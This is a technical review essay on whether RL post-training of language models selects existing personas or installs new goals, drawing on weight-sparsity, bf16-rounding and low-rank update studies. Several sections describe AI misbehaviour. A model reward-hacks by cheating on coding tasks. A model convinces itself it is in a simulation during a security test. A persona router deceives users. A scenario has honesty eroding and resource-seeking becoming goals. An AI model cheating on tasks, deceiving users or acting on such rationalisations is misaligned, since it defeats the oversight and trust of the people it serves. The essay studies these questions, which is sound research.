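A tiny change to a real network can have an enormous effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting a single weight can raise a model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, a thousandfold. Apple's summary of its researchers' work, *The Super Weight*, reports that Llama-7B has one such weight in an early layer. Without it the model cannot produce meaningful text, whereas deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger, does little harm. The super weight produces a huge activation that passes through all the later layers regardless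 of the prompt and holds down the probability of common filler words. Qin and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report a similar collapse after switching off three to ten neurons.

These results show that a small change can matter, but they give little evidence that one can create a new mechanism, because there are far more ways to break a mechanism than to make one. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested both deleting weights and training them. Deletion reproduced the collapse in five models, raising perplexity 3,663-fold in the small model OLMo-1B, but had no measurable effect in five others, where they chose the weights by size alone. They then trained only the weights they had identified as super weights in OLMo-1B, from 100 to 8,192 of them, on four-choice science questions. Accuracy fell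 from 61% to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64%, and an ordinary low-rank adapter raised it to about 67%.

The most important weights were therefore the worst ones to train alone. The result for the randomly chosen weights better supports the installation view, because training them improved the model even though they made up only about three in every million of its weights. But the gain was small, and the model could already do the task fairly well.

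A theorem deals with the constructive question more generally. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, ask what rank is enough to turn one network into another. Take a frozen, fully connected network with L layers of width D, and a target network of the same width with K layers, where K is no greater than L. Under mild conditions, and if K divides L evenly, adapters of rank

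R ≥ D × K / L

in every layer can make the frozen network compute exactly the target's function. The proof also lets the biases change, which are the constants that each layer adds to its output. The frozen weights can even be random. The reason is that rank accumulates with depth: if each of L matrices in a chain changes by rank R, their product can change by as much as rank RL, so many thin adapters can together do the work of a thick one.

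For a frozen network of width 4,096 with 32 layers, this gives a rank of 128 to reproduce a single-layer target and 4,096, which is full rank, to reproduce a 32-layer target. In the single-layer case, the adapters contain 33.6 million trainable numbers, twice as many as the layer they reproduce. For transformers, the kind of network used in language models, Zeng and Lee prove that a rank of half the embedding size is enough to match any target of the same size. For an embedding size of 4,096, that is a rank of 2,048.

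So low-rank updates can install a function that the frozen network never had, but the theorem's guarantee for an arbitrary function uses ranks far above one. The theorem proves only that suitable adapters exist. It doesn't show that training would find them, it puts no limit on their norm, and its transformer version leaves out skip connections, the paths in real models that carry activations past a layer unchanged. Most relevant here, the required rank falls when the frozen network is already close to the target. If the two differ only in a goal vector, as in the toy planner, a single rank-one adapter is enough to retarget the network.

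The number of weights an update changes can be a misleading guide to what the update can do. In a companion result, Zeng and Lee prove that retraining every layer of a random network except the first cannot reproduce even a one-layer target. This retraining adjusts about fifteen times as many parameters as the rank-128 adapters in the example above, but it fails because the first layer stays frozen.

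### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

If post-training did install an aim, that aim could take several forms, which Marks and colleagues arrange along a spectrum. At one end is the shoggoth, named after an alien monster from horror fiction that AI researchers like to draw wearing a smiling mask. In this view, the network itself has aims, plays the Assistant because doing so serves them, and might stop playing it in a situation unlike its training. At the other end, the network resembles an operating system or a simulation engine. It runs characters but has no aims of its own, so any goal the system pursues belongs to a character.

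The operating-system picture allows light modifications to the engine. For example, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document that purported to explain how to make anthrax. The document had no user or assistant, so there was no character to refuse, but the model changed the subject every time. A filter on everything the engine writes would explain this without any new agency, and so would Assistant traits that had carried over into other text.

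The router is an intermediate case, in which post-training adds a lightweight mechanism that chooses which persona to run. Its choices, taken together, serve a goal that none of the personas has. For example, if developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to keep a set of assistants with different personalities, estimate how bored the user is, and switch assistants when the estimate gets too high. Each assistant could be sincere, and none would need to care about engagement.

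Marks and colleagues give a second example, which involves deception. In it, a base model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might usually play Alice and switch to Bob when those Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial is truthful, so the system deceives its users although neither character lies. A researcher who looked for dishonesty in the active persona could then find none.

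Of the three pictures, the router fits best with a small weight change. The characters already exist and the base model can probably already tell when someone is bored, so training only has to link that detection to the choice of character. In the toy example, this link is a context-dependent change to the selector. It is less clear whether the link amounts to goal-directed computation, because the engagement loop reacts to an estimate and doesn't compare the consequences of different actions. Marks and colleagues call the router's agency ambiguous, and expect that its aim would be easy to guess from the training and might not carry over to very different situations. That makes it less alarming than a shoggoth, but a router could still become more elaborate as training continues.

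*RL creates split personas*, an August 2026 essay, applies a router-like picture to current models. It proposes that RL teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in each context. If some coding tasks reward cheating, the model learns a tendency to cheat in general and a tendency to cheat on similar tasks. Other training cancels the general tendency but leaves much of the specific one, so the same model can behave well in conversation and cheat egregiously on a hard programming task. The essay counts beliefs as part of a persona. It cites a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if the model was on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A model may stop concluding that such settings are real if training never rewards that conclusion.

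The essay offers no new experiments, and its author is unsure whether its account is better than a rival one, in which a single persona learns to work out what the grader wants and does that everywhere. Switching among familiar characters would be conditional reweighting, whereas a single persona that wants above all to satisfy graders would be closer to retargeting, because few characters in pretraining text have that as their main aim.

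A mismatch between the Assistant's character and the system's behaviour also would not prove that post-training had installed new goal-directed computation. Marks and colleagues point out that another persona might be playing the Assistant and altering the performance to serve its own goals. All the agency would then still come from characters. A model's statements about its hidden goals are weak evidence too. When the researchers started a sentence about a secret goal in Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, the model completed it with making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the answer probably came from a familiar character.

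### The argument from AlphaZero

RL can create goal-directed computation without any persona, as it did in the superhuman game-playing networks that Marks and colleagues cite. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned to judge positions by playing against itself, and the network has no persona that could be doing the judging.

AlphaZero is poor evidence about small updates, though. Training shaped all of its weights from a random start, and its programmers wrote the procedure that searches through future moves, so its planning did not come from RL alone. Board games also provide a clear result after every game and an opponent that improves at the same pace, while a language model that began with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof to learn from.

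The usual reply is that training can more easily reuse a pretrained network's ability to simulate characters. This is a good reason to expect training to reweight those characters before it builds a new planner. It is a much weaker reason to expect reweighting before retargeting, because retargeting also reuses what exists, keeping the whole planner and changing only its goal. Someone who accepts that gradient descent tends to reuse existing machinery can still think that the reward determines which goals the machinery serves.

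The reply also concerns what training finds first, and longer training might go beyond that. Marks and colleagues suggest that personas could stop being the easy solution if developers train models on tasks remote from human experience, such as interpreting data from industrial sensors or genomes, or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. No character in the pretraining text would show how to do these tasks.

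### Forecasts for heavier reinforcement learning

*AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development published in 2025, describes how this change might happen. In the scenario, pretraining gives a model circuitry for simulating any author, and early post-training fixes the author's properties, so that the model becomes a helpful, harmless and honest assistant by default. The scenario agrees with the selection view up to this point. Long training on difficult tasks then distorts the assistant's identity. Its concept of honesty may narrow until convenient phrasing no longer counts as a lie, or helpfulness may start to outweigh honesty when the two conflict. Subgoals such as gaining information, gathering resources and impressing people may also become goals in themselves. The model first pursues them because they help it to be a good assistant. Working through that justification every time takes computation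 and sometimes interferes with the model's work, so training gradually removes the justification and leaves the subgoals. With more training, the original identity becomes unrecognisable.

The scenario presents this forecast as best-guess speculation and stresses how uncertain it is. Readers of the persona paper raised it in discussion and asked whether the new goals would belong to the Assistant or to the underlying network. A defender of the forecast answered that they would be the Assistant's, but that heavy RL would break down the distinction. The two sides agreed that something descended from the Assistant would survive and would look less and less like any character from pretraining. This would be retargeting and refinement continued for so long that selection no longer describes the result. There would be no second agent hidden behind the Assistant, but studying the original character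 would no longer show what the later one is like.

*How does reinforcement learning affect models*, an April 2026 essay, makes a bolder forecast. It imagines a model that has learned to predict rude Larry, polite Bob and clever, honest Alice. SFT makes the model write less like Larry and more like Bob and Alice. Weak RL might do much the same, but strong RL rewards any strategy that works, including ones that none of the three would use. The essay predicts that the persona account then "completely breaks", but it doesn't say where the transition lies or how to measure it.

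The main evidence for this view is that, under enough RL pressure, a model's written reasoning can become harder to read and a less faithful record of how it reached its answer. If training only chose among humanlike characters, their reasoning should stay humanlike. But Marks and colleagues are unsure whether models treat written reasoning as part of the Assistant's speech or as a scratchpad for producing the Assistant's answer. This uncertainty weakens the evidence, because a scratchpad could turn into gibberish while the Assistant's character stayed the same.

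### Where the two views part

Proponents of both views accept that post-training can alter characters and that RL can in principle create new goals. They disagree about what happens at the scale of real post-training, including whether the change is really small. The count of unchanged weights depends on the number format and the tolerance, and an update that looks small after a short run may not stay small after a long one.

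They also disagree about whether the update's sparsity and low rank reflect what the model learned. If these properties come mainly from the optimiser and the number format, they are weak evidence about the model's goals. If they come from the task, a sparse, low-rank update may mean that training changed only one or two things, although the planner shows that one of those things could be the objective.

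The selection view is more plausible if specifying a new goal takes far more information than a sparse reward can supply. It loses this advantage if a goal can be a short pointer to concepts the network already has, like the vector g in the toy example.

The last disagreement is about whether anyone has found a post-trained model with an ability or aim that no reasonable amount of prompting or sampling could draw from its base model. Finding such an ability would show that small updates can build or rewire mechanisms in the model, but finding such an aim would be much more direct evidence that they can install new goal-directed computation.

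## Are most weights really left unchanged?

The selection view predicts a small weight change, and the installation view requires only a small one, so both are consistent with RL leaving most of a model's weights unchanged. The claim that RL does this comes mainly from comparing saved copies of models.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public checkpoints of the same model from before and after a training stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. In the ten models of their main comparison, RL or preference training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of RL straight from its base model, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

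The preference-training results vary widely. DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, and 95% in the 70-billion-parameter version. KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs, left 96% unchanged in one model and 81% in another. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model, left 76% to 91% unchanged in four models. ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one stage, left 77% unchanged in one model and 53% in another. The 53% result appears in the paper's appendix and is well outside its headline range.

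Even at the highest of these figures, 4% of the weights changed. In a model with seven billion weights, that is 280 million, far more than the roughly 4,000 that the edit needed to reverse the toy planner's goal. The changed weights were spread over almost every matrix in the network, except for the normalisation layers, which hardly changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues think RL leaves so many weights unchanged mainly because it trains a model on text it was already likely to write. When a model went through SFT on correct answers it had produced itself, 91% of its weights stayed the same. When DPO used data unlike the model's own output, fewer than 8% did. A penalty for moving away from the starting model made almost no difference, with 69.8% of the weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without. The evidence about data is suggestive, but much of it comes from public checkpoints, which can also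 differ in learning rate and length of training.

### Retraining only the changed weights

If the changed weights form a real subnetwork, training them alone should be enough to match the result of full training. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model normally, listed the weights that had changed, then retrained the starting model on the same data with all the other weights frozen. They ran this test with DPO and with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps in an answer.

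The restricted models did slightly better than the fully trained ones. For DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9% accuracy on the tests, compared with 40.3% for the fully trained model. For PRIME, the averages on a set of mathematics problems were 72.2% and 69.8%. At the usual tolerance, 94% of the two versions' weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. At a tolerance of 0.0001, all of them matched.

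Much of that agreement was guaranteed, though, because both versions keep the starting values outside the subnetwork. If the PRIME run left 77% of the weights unchanged, as in the released PRIME model, then 77 of the 90.5 percentage points come from weights that changed in neither version. Only about three in five of the remaining weights matched. The perfect match at the looser tolerance is hard to interpret without knowing how many weights training changed by more than 0.0001.

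The test also needs a comparison with another set of weights, because the list came from a finished training run and might be no better than a random one. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After 320 steps of RL on all the weights, the model averaged 57.4% on four mathematics tests. Training only a random 74% of the weights in its main matrices gave 55.3%, and training only a different 59%, chosen because their values were small, gave 56.7%. So a model can reach a similar score without training many of its weights, even when they weren't chosen using the results of an earlier run. Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment shows that the unchanged weights did not need to change, but not that the others were the only ones that could have produced the result.

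### How rounding hides small steps

Most of these models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps about three significant digits. Between any power of two and the next, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values. A weight of 0.05 lies between 1/32 and 1/16, where neighbouring values are

(1/32) / 128 ≈ 0.00024

apart. Suppose the optimiser tries to add 0.000003 to this weight. The nearest value that bf16 can hold is still the old one, because the step is far less than half the gap, so the computer writes the old value back. If bf16 is the only copy, the next step starts from the same place and disappears too. A thousand such steps in the same direction would leave the weight exactly where it was.

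The step size in this example is realistic. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used a learning rate of 0.000003 to train five models from three families on mathematics problems with GRPO. They used a version of the Adam optimiser, as nearly all language model training does. Adam divides the average of a weight's recent gradients by their typical size, so its steps are usually about as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradients. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were not zero, but about 99% of the stored weights did not change.

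Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that at this learning rate a typical step can change only weights smaller than about 0.0008. In the models they examined, the median weight was about 0.012, and 96% of the weights were above that limit. Rounding could also explain why the weights in normalisation layers change so little. They usually start at 1, where the gaps between bf16 values are many times wider than at 0.05, so a small step is even less likely to change them.

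These measurements undermine one of Mukherjee and colleagues' interpretations. From the saved checkpoints of a PRIME run, they concluded that 72% of the weights never received an update, while another 8% received updates that cancelled out. But a weight's saved value can stay the same through hundreds of non-zero gradients, so checkpoints don't show whether the weight received no updates or only updates too small to change that value.

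Most training software keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. Small steps add up in that copy, and the software rounds it to bf16 to run the model. The weight of 0.05 would then move to the next bf16 value after about 41 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky also tried this, and more than 99.4% of the bf16 weights still stayed the same from one step to the next. They were interested because sending only the changed weights to the machines that run the model can cut each transfer from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes.

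If rounding produces the sparsity, removing the rounding should remove it. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training entirely in float32. Describing that test, Miahi and Belilovsky say the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same, while Zhu and colleagues say the sparsity mostly disappeared. In their own training, Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more updates would be large enough to register. They report that the sparsity largely disappeared, but give no figures. When Miahi and Belilovsky raised the learning rate tenfold, from 0.0000005 to 0.000005, the number of changed weights rose steadily, but more than 97% still stayed the same over 32 steps. The two results are compatible, because many more weights can change over a full run than over 32 steps.

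If a company releases a model in bf16, the weights that didn't change in that format are unchanged in the model people use. Tiny movements that exist only in the float32 copy don't affect what the released model writes, so all of its new behaviour comes from the weights that did change. But the share of weights that changed doesn't show whether RL taught the model a few things or many, because the same training can produce a sparse update in one format and a dense one in another, with equal performance.

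### The threshold decides the percentage

Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if it differs by no more than 0.00001. For weights above about 0.002, adjacent bf16 values are further apart than this tolerance, so any change counts. For smaller weights, the tolerance can hide real changes. Zhu and colleagues point out that a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged, even though more than a hundred other bf16 values lie in between. In an appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues repeat the count with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which makes the comparison almost exact. The count hardly changes for some models but changes greatly for others.

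| Model | Method | Unchanged at 0.00001 | Unchanged at 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B (base, then SFT) | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |

The KTO model had the highest figure in the original comparison. Under the stricter test it falls below both versions of Tülu 3.

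Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one that grows with the weight. They count two values w and w′ as equal if

|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |w′|).

Neighbouring bf16 values always differ by more than this, so a weight in that format counts as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. By this test, RL left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6% and 19%. RL still changed fewer weights than SFT, but it changed most of the weights in several models.

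Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, measured two of the same RL models with the fixed tolerance. They found 70% of the weights unchanged in DeepCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to write code, and 77% in DeepScaleR, a mathematics model of the same size. Zhu and colleagues had found 46% and 54% unchanged in the same models. The tolerance can account for only part of the difference, because it hides bf16 changes only in weights smaller than about 0.002, and by Miahi and Belilovsky's figures roughly a tenth of the weights in a similar model are that small. The two groups may have handled the files differently, for example by comparing a bf16 file with a float32 one. Wu and colleagues also found that SFT does not always change more weights than RL. One of their SFT models kept 60% of its weights unchanged, while one of their RL models kept only 47%.

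In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tried six thresholds on the same pair of updates. They started with Granite 3.3, an eight-billion-parameter IBM model. They trained it further on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text, a stage they call mid-training, and then applied RL.

| Smallest change that counts | Unchanged after mid-training | Unchanged after RL |
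|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the weight | 2.1% | 82.3% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 95.0% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 20.1% | 99.5% |

At every threshold, RL changed far fewer weights than mid-training did, but the share it changed ranges from 18% to 0.5%, depending on the threshold. Runwal and colleagues use the 1% threshold to conclude that RL refines about 5% of the weights. If the checkpoints are in bf16, that threshold excludes every weight that moved only to a neighbouring value, since neighbouring values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. Nearly three quarters of the weights that changed by more than 0.1% changed by less than 1%.

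A high enough threshold can hide a subnetwork of changed weights. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) found no weights that had changed by more than a hundredth of a standard deviation. For weights like those Miahi and Belilovsky measured, that is about 0.00018. At the learning rate Zhu and colleagues used, 0.000001, a weight would typically need about 180 steps in the same direction to move that far. Verma worked with one or a few graphics processors, and a short run with small updates could easily change many stored values without moving any past the threshold. The result is therefore weak evidence against a subnetwork.

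### Do separate runs change the same weights?

Zhu and colleagues accept that bf16 rounding makes the update look sparser than it is, but they don't think it is the whole explanation. Their main reason is that separate training runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five RL models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on different data with different algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that both runs had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In one attention matrix in the middle of the network, this ratio averaged 0.58. It would have been 0.43 if the weights changed in each run were independent of those changed in the others. Six other matrices in the same layer gave similar results.

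Suppose that two runs each change 60% of the weights. If the runs are independent, both will change the same 36% of the weights, and at least one will change 84%, so the ratio of shared changes to all changes is 0.36/0.84 = 0.43. A ratio of 0.58 means that one run also changed about 73% of the weights that the other changed, compared with 60% for independent runs.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that separate training runs change many of the same weights. In two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When they compared a DPO run with a PRIME run on different data, 59% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other (23% expected by chance), and the overlap in the other direction was 33% (13% expected by chance). They suggest that the pretrained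 model contains a partly reusable subnetwork.

Rounding could produce much of this overlap by itself. The chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change, but small weights register a step much more easily than large ones, and runs that start from the same model have the same small weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the weights are small and change in 90% of runs, while the other half are large and change in 30%. Each run then changes 60% of the weights. Two independent runs will both change

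0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 45%

of them, and at least one run will change 75%. The ratio is 0.60, slightly above the one Zhu and colleagues found, although in this example training has no preference for any weight beyond its size.

Zhu and colleagues reply that the training software they examined keeps its running totals in float32, so small steps are not lost during training. That is true, but the software still rounds the final weights to bf16, and large weights must change by more before their rounded values change.

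Their other reply is an experiment in which they rewrote two layers of a four-billion-parameter model without changing the function the layers computed. They rotated some matrices and reordered the attention heads in one of the layers, which put different numbers in each position. After RL, the overlap with an ordinary run in which weights changed fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. This is good evidence that the pattern comes from the starting weights and not from the training data. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the geometry of the pretrained matrices, but rounding would produce the same result, because rotating or reordering a matrix also changes which positions hold small numbers. A better test would be to calculate the chance overlap separately for weights of similar size and check whether the real overlap still exceeds it.

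Even where two runs change the same weights, they may change them in different ways. Wu and colleagues compared the updates of two RL models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and did the same for a pair with seven billion parameters. All four models were trained on mathematics, yet in nearly every layer the two updates in each pair were close to orthogonal, so you could predict almost nothing about the direction of one from the direction of the other. If RL adjusted the same few controls in the pretrained network each time, we would expect the updates to point in similar directions. Different weight changes could still have the same effect on the network's internal processing, but finding that two runs changed the same weights doesn't show that they do.

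### Does the footprint grow with training?

More training usually changes more weights. In the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share of unchanged weights fell quickly at first and then levelled off near 80%. Runwal and colleagues found that the share of Granite's weights that had changed, by their 1% threshold, grew from about 1.5% after 20 steps to between 5% and 6% after 960. The share grew in nearly the same way when they applied RL to the base model without mid-training, which suggests that the training settings strongly influence how many weights change.

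Wu and colleagues found the same trend in a one-billion-parameter model and a four-billion-parameter model that another group had trained with PPO. Fewer weights remained at their starting values as training went on. Accuracy rose and fell during training, so more changed weights did not reliably mean a better model.

The share of changed weights grows much more slowly than it would if each step changed a new set of weights. In Miahi and Belilovsky's models, fewer than 3% of the weights had changed after 32 steps. If every step had changed a random 1%, about 28% would have changed. Most steps must therefore be changing weights that have changed recently, or changing them back. Rounding would also produce this pattern, because the same small weights remain the easiest to change.

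A curve can level off because the learning rate is falling, so this does not prove that training has found all the weights it needs. Runwal and colleagues report that most of the movement in their runs, measured by the norm of the update, happened in the first 200 to 400 steps. In the hybrid model they also studied, the attention layers had covered 80% of their final distance by step 400. But the learning rate was falling throughout, and if it fell steadily to zero over the planned 1,000 steps, a weight moving in a constant direction would have covered 64% of its distance by step 400 anyway. A weight moving at random would typically have covered nearly 90%.

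The longest run that Zhu and colleagues examined is the clearest exception to the claim that most weights stay the same. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The training left 38% of the weights unchanged in that model and 36% in a later version. In three other RL models with the same starting point, each trained on mathematics or code alone, between 46% and 54% of the weights were unchanged. The ProRL models were trained for longer and on more varied data, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed to the difference.

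DeepSeek-R1-Zero, however, kept 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps, and Mukherjee and colleagues use it to argue that the effect of longer training fades. But it is a far larger model than ProRL's, and they found that larger models in the same family tend to keep more of their weights unchanged. They also measured it with the fixed tolerance, while the ProRL figures come from the stricter test. For DeepCoder and DeepScaleR, the published results of those two tests differ by about 24 percentage points.

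## Is the change low-rank, and does its shape matter?

Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changes a minority of the weights, but the changes span almost every direction. In four models trained with DPO, KTO, PRIME and GRPO, the update matrices averaged between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum rank. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They reduced each matrix's update to a single direction, and the models kept about 99% of their accuracy on reasoning tests.

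Both results can be true, because rank ignores strength. Suppose that ΔW is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with one route of strength 10 and 4,095 routes of strength 0.8. No strength is zero, so the rank is 4,096, the maximum. The stable rank is

(10² + 4,095 × 0.8²) / 10² ≈ 27,

and the leading route has 10/√2,721 ≈ 19% of the update's norm. The spectrum is invented, but Cai and colleagues measured an average share of 19.3% in a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In random noise of this size, the leading route would have about 3%. RL updates can therefore have one unusually strong direction and still be full-rank.

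A rank near the maximum is also weak evidence about learning, because even slight noise gives a rank-one matrix full rank, and rounding the weights to bf16 adds such noise. The stable rank is more informative. In Hoy and colleagues' GRPO runs, it averaged 60 after one task and 103 after four tasks in a row, far below the maximum but far above one.

### Cutting an update down to one direction

Cai and colleagues studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families. They compared five RL algorithms with SFT and with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. For each matrix, they kept only the leading rank-1 component of the update, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, scaled it up to match the norm of the whole update, and added it to the base model. On average, the result had 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy. This is a ratio of total accuracies, so the share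 of the improvement that was kept is slightly lower. If RL had raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, a model with 99.17% of the final accuracy would have kept about 98% of the gain.

The method also worked outside mathematics. A four-billion-parameter model that learned a simple form of poker by playing against itself beat one of Google's small Gemini models 65% of the time. With the cut-down update, it won 62% of the time.

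If the leading direction has 19% of the norm, scaling it up to the full norm makes it about five times as strong as training made it. When Cai and colleagues varied the strength, accuracy peaked at roughly 0.7 of the full norm, which is still more than three times the trained strength. The experiment shows that amplifying the leading direction is enough to produce the gain, but not that the trained model's gain comes from that direction. Other strong directions also produced much of the improvement on their own, though less than the first, so several mutually orthogonal changes can produce similar improvements.

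Other kinds of training seem to give very different results. "Accuracy kept" is the share of the fully trained model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

| Training | Average norm of update | Leading direction's share of norm | Accuracy kept, one direction | Accuracy kept, 90% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62% | 93% |
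| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56% | 89% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 47% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23% |

The 2.5% figure doesn't measure how much of what the model learned lies in the leading SFT direction, because the scaling step probably broke the model. That step put an update about a thousand times as large as the RL one into a single direction, at 13 times its trained strength. The resulting model did far worse than the same base model after only 5% of an RL run, which scored 62% on this test. The last column is a fairer comparison, because scaling hardly matters when 90% of the directions remain. The SFT model still lost more than half its accuracy there, so its update does seem to depend on many weak directions.

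Cai and colleagues also found that the RL-trained model's text differed from the base model's mostly at openings such as "Alright" and at turning points such as "But" and "Wait". When the base model continued from the first 20 tokens written by a model with only the leading direction of the update, it came close to the accuracy of the fully updated model. This fits the selection view well, since the base model could evidently continue as a careful solver once the text had begun that way. But these results come from a mathematics test, which would not detect a change in the model's aims.

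### How steadily the direction evolves

Cai and colleagues tracked how the leading direction changes during training by taking its output pattern u₁ at each checkpoint. For each matrix, they looked for one weighted sum of u₁'s coordinates that rose and fell with the model's accuracy across checkpoints. The average R² was 0.914, where 1 would be a perfect fit. However, u₁ has thousands of coordinates and a training run normally has far fewer checkpoints, so this method would find a nearly perfect fit even in random numbers.

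Their forecasts are better evidence. Using only the first 40% of a DAPO run, they extrapolated the leading direction to the end of training. The resulting model averaged 53.3% on six tests, compared with 46.3% for the checkpoint they started from and 53.4% for the fully trained model. The forecasts recovered about two thirds of the remaining improvement with GRPO and about half with RLOO, a similar algorithm. The weights seem to start moving in a useful direction early in RL and then mostly continue along it.

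### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation of why RL updates look the way they do. They describe three effects, which they call gates.

The first gate limits how far the outputs move. In RL, the model learns from answers it has just written, and clipping or a KL penalty restrains each step, so the output distribution shifts by no more than some small KL divergence K. For a small step δ in the weights,

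KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the outputs respond to each combination of weight changes. If that response is at least μ in every direction the step might take, then ½μ‖δ‖² ≤ K, and therefore

‖δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ).

The second gate determines where the step goes. A pretrained matrix is much stronger in some directions than in others, and Zhu and colleagues call these its principal directions. They argue that changing them would disturb the outputs a great deal, so a restrained step changes less sensitive directions instead. The third gate is bf16 rounding, which makes the update look sparser.

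Zhu and colleagues prove the bound on a single step and some of its consequences. No singular value of the matrix can change by more than ‖ΔW‖₂, the largest singular value of the update. The strongest k directions, taken together, can rotate only by an angle θ with

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁),

where σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are singular values of the original matrix. These are standard results about matrices, and they hold for any small update, whatever training method produced it. They show that a small step cannot disturb the principal directions much. That RL steers away from those directions is a hypothesis, and its support comes from measurements.

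The bound also needs μ to be well above zero, but many directions in a large network's weight space hardly affect its outputs, so the weights can change a lot while the outputs change little. In Hoy and colleagues' runs on the arithmetic puzzle, evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO did, yet changed the model's outputs on the puzzle less, with a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.21, against 0.38 for GRPO.

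As evidence of steering, Zhu and colleagues report that RL changed fewer "principal weights" than chance would predict. They identified these weights by rebuilding each original matrix from its strongest routes alone and taking the largest entries of the result. But principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides changes in large weights most often. Most of the principal weights that RL did change were small. The second and third gates would both produce this shortfall in changed principal weights, so the measurement cannot separate their effects.

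Their rotation test intervenes directly. As the previous section described, they rewrote two layers without altering what the layers compute, and RL then changed a different set of entries there. In an attention layer, a value matrix W_v feeds into an output matrix W_o, and Zhu and colleagues multiplied both by the same rotation R:

W_v′ = W_vR and W_o′ = W_oR.

The layer's output then contains the product RRᵀ, which is the identity, so the rotation cancels. Under plain gradient descent the update would also rotate, to ΔW_vR, and the network would learn the same function while changing different entries. Which entries change therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how to write the matrix. It is unclear whether the test measures anything about principal directions, because rotating the two matrices leaves their singular values unchanged.

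### Singular values barely change

In the models Zhu and colleagues examined, RL left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the principal directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. Qi and colleagues found less of a contrast. They compared the list of singular values before and after each of 29 training stages, in 12 chains of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The cosine similarity was above 0.9999 for every stage, whether SFT or RL.

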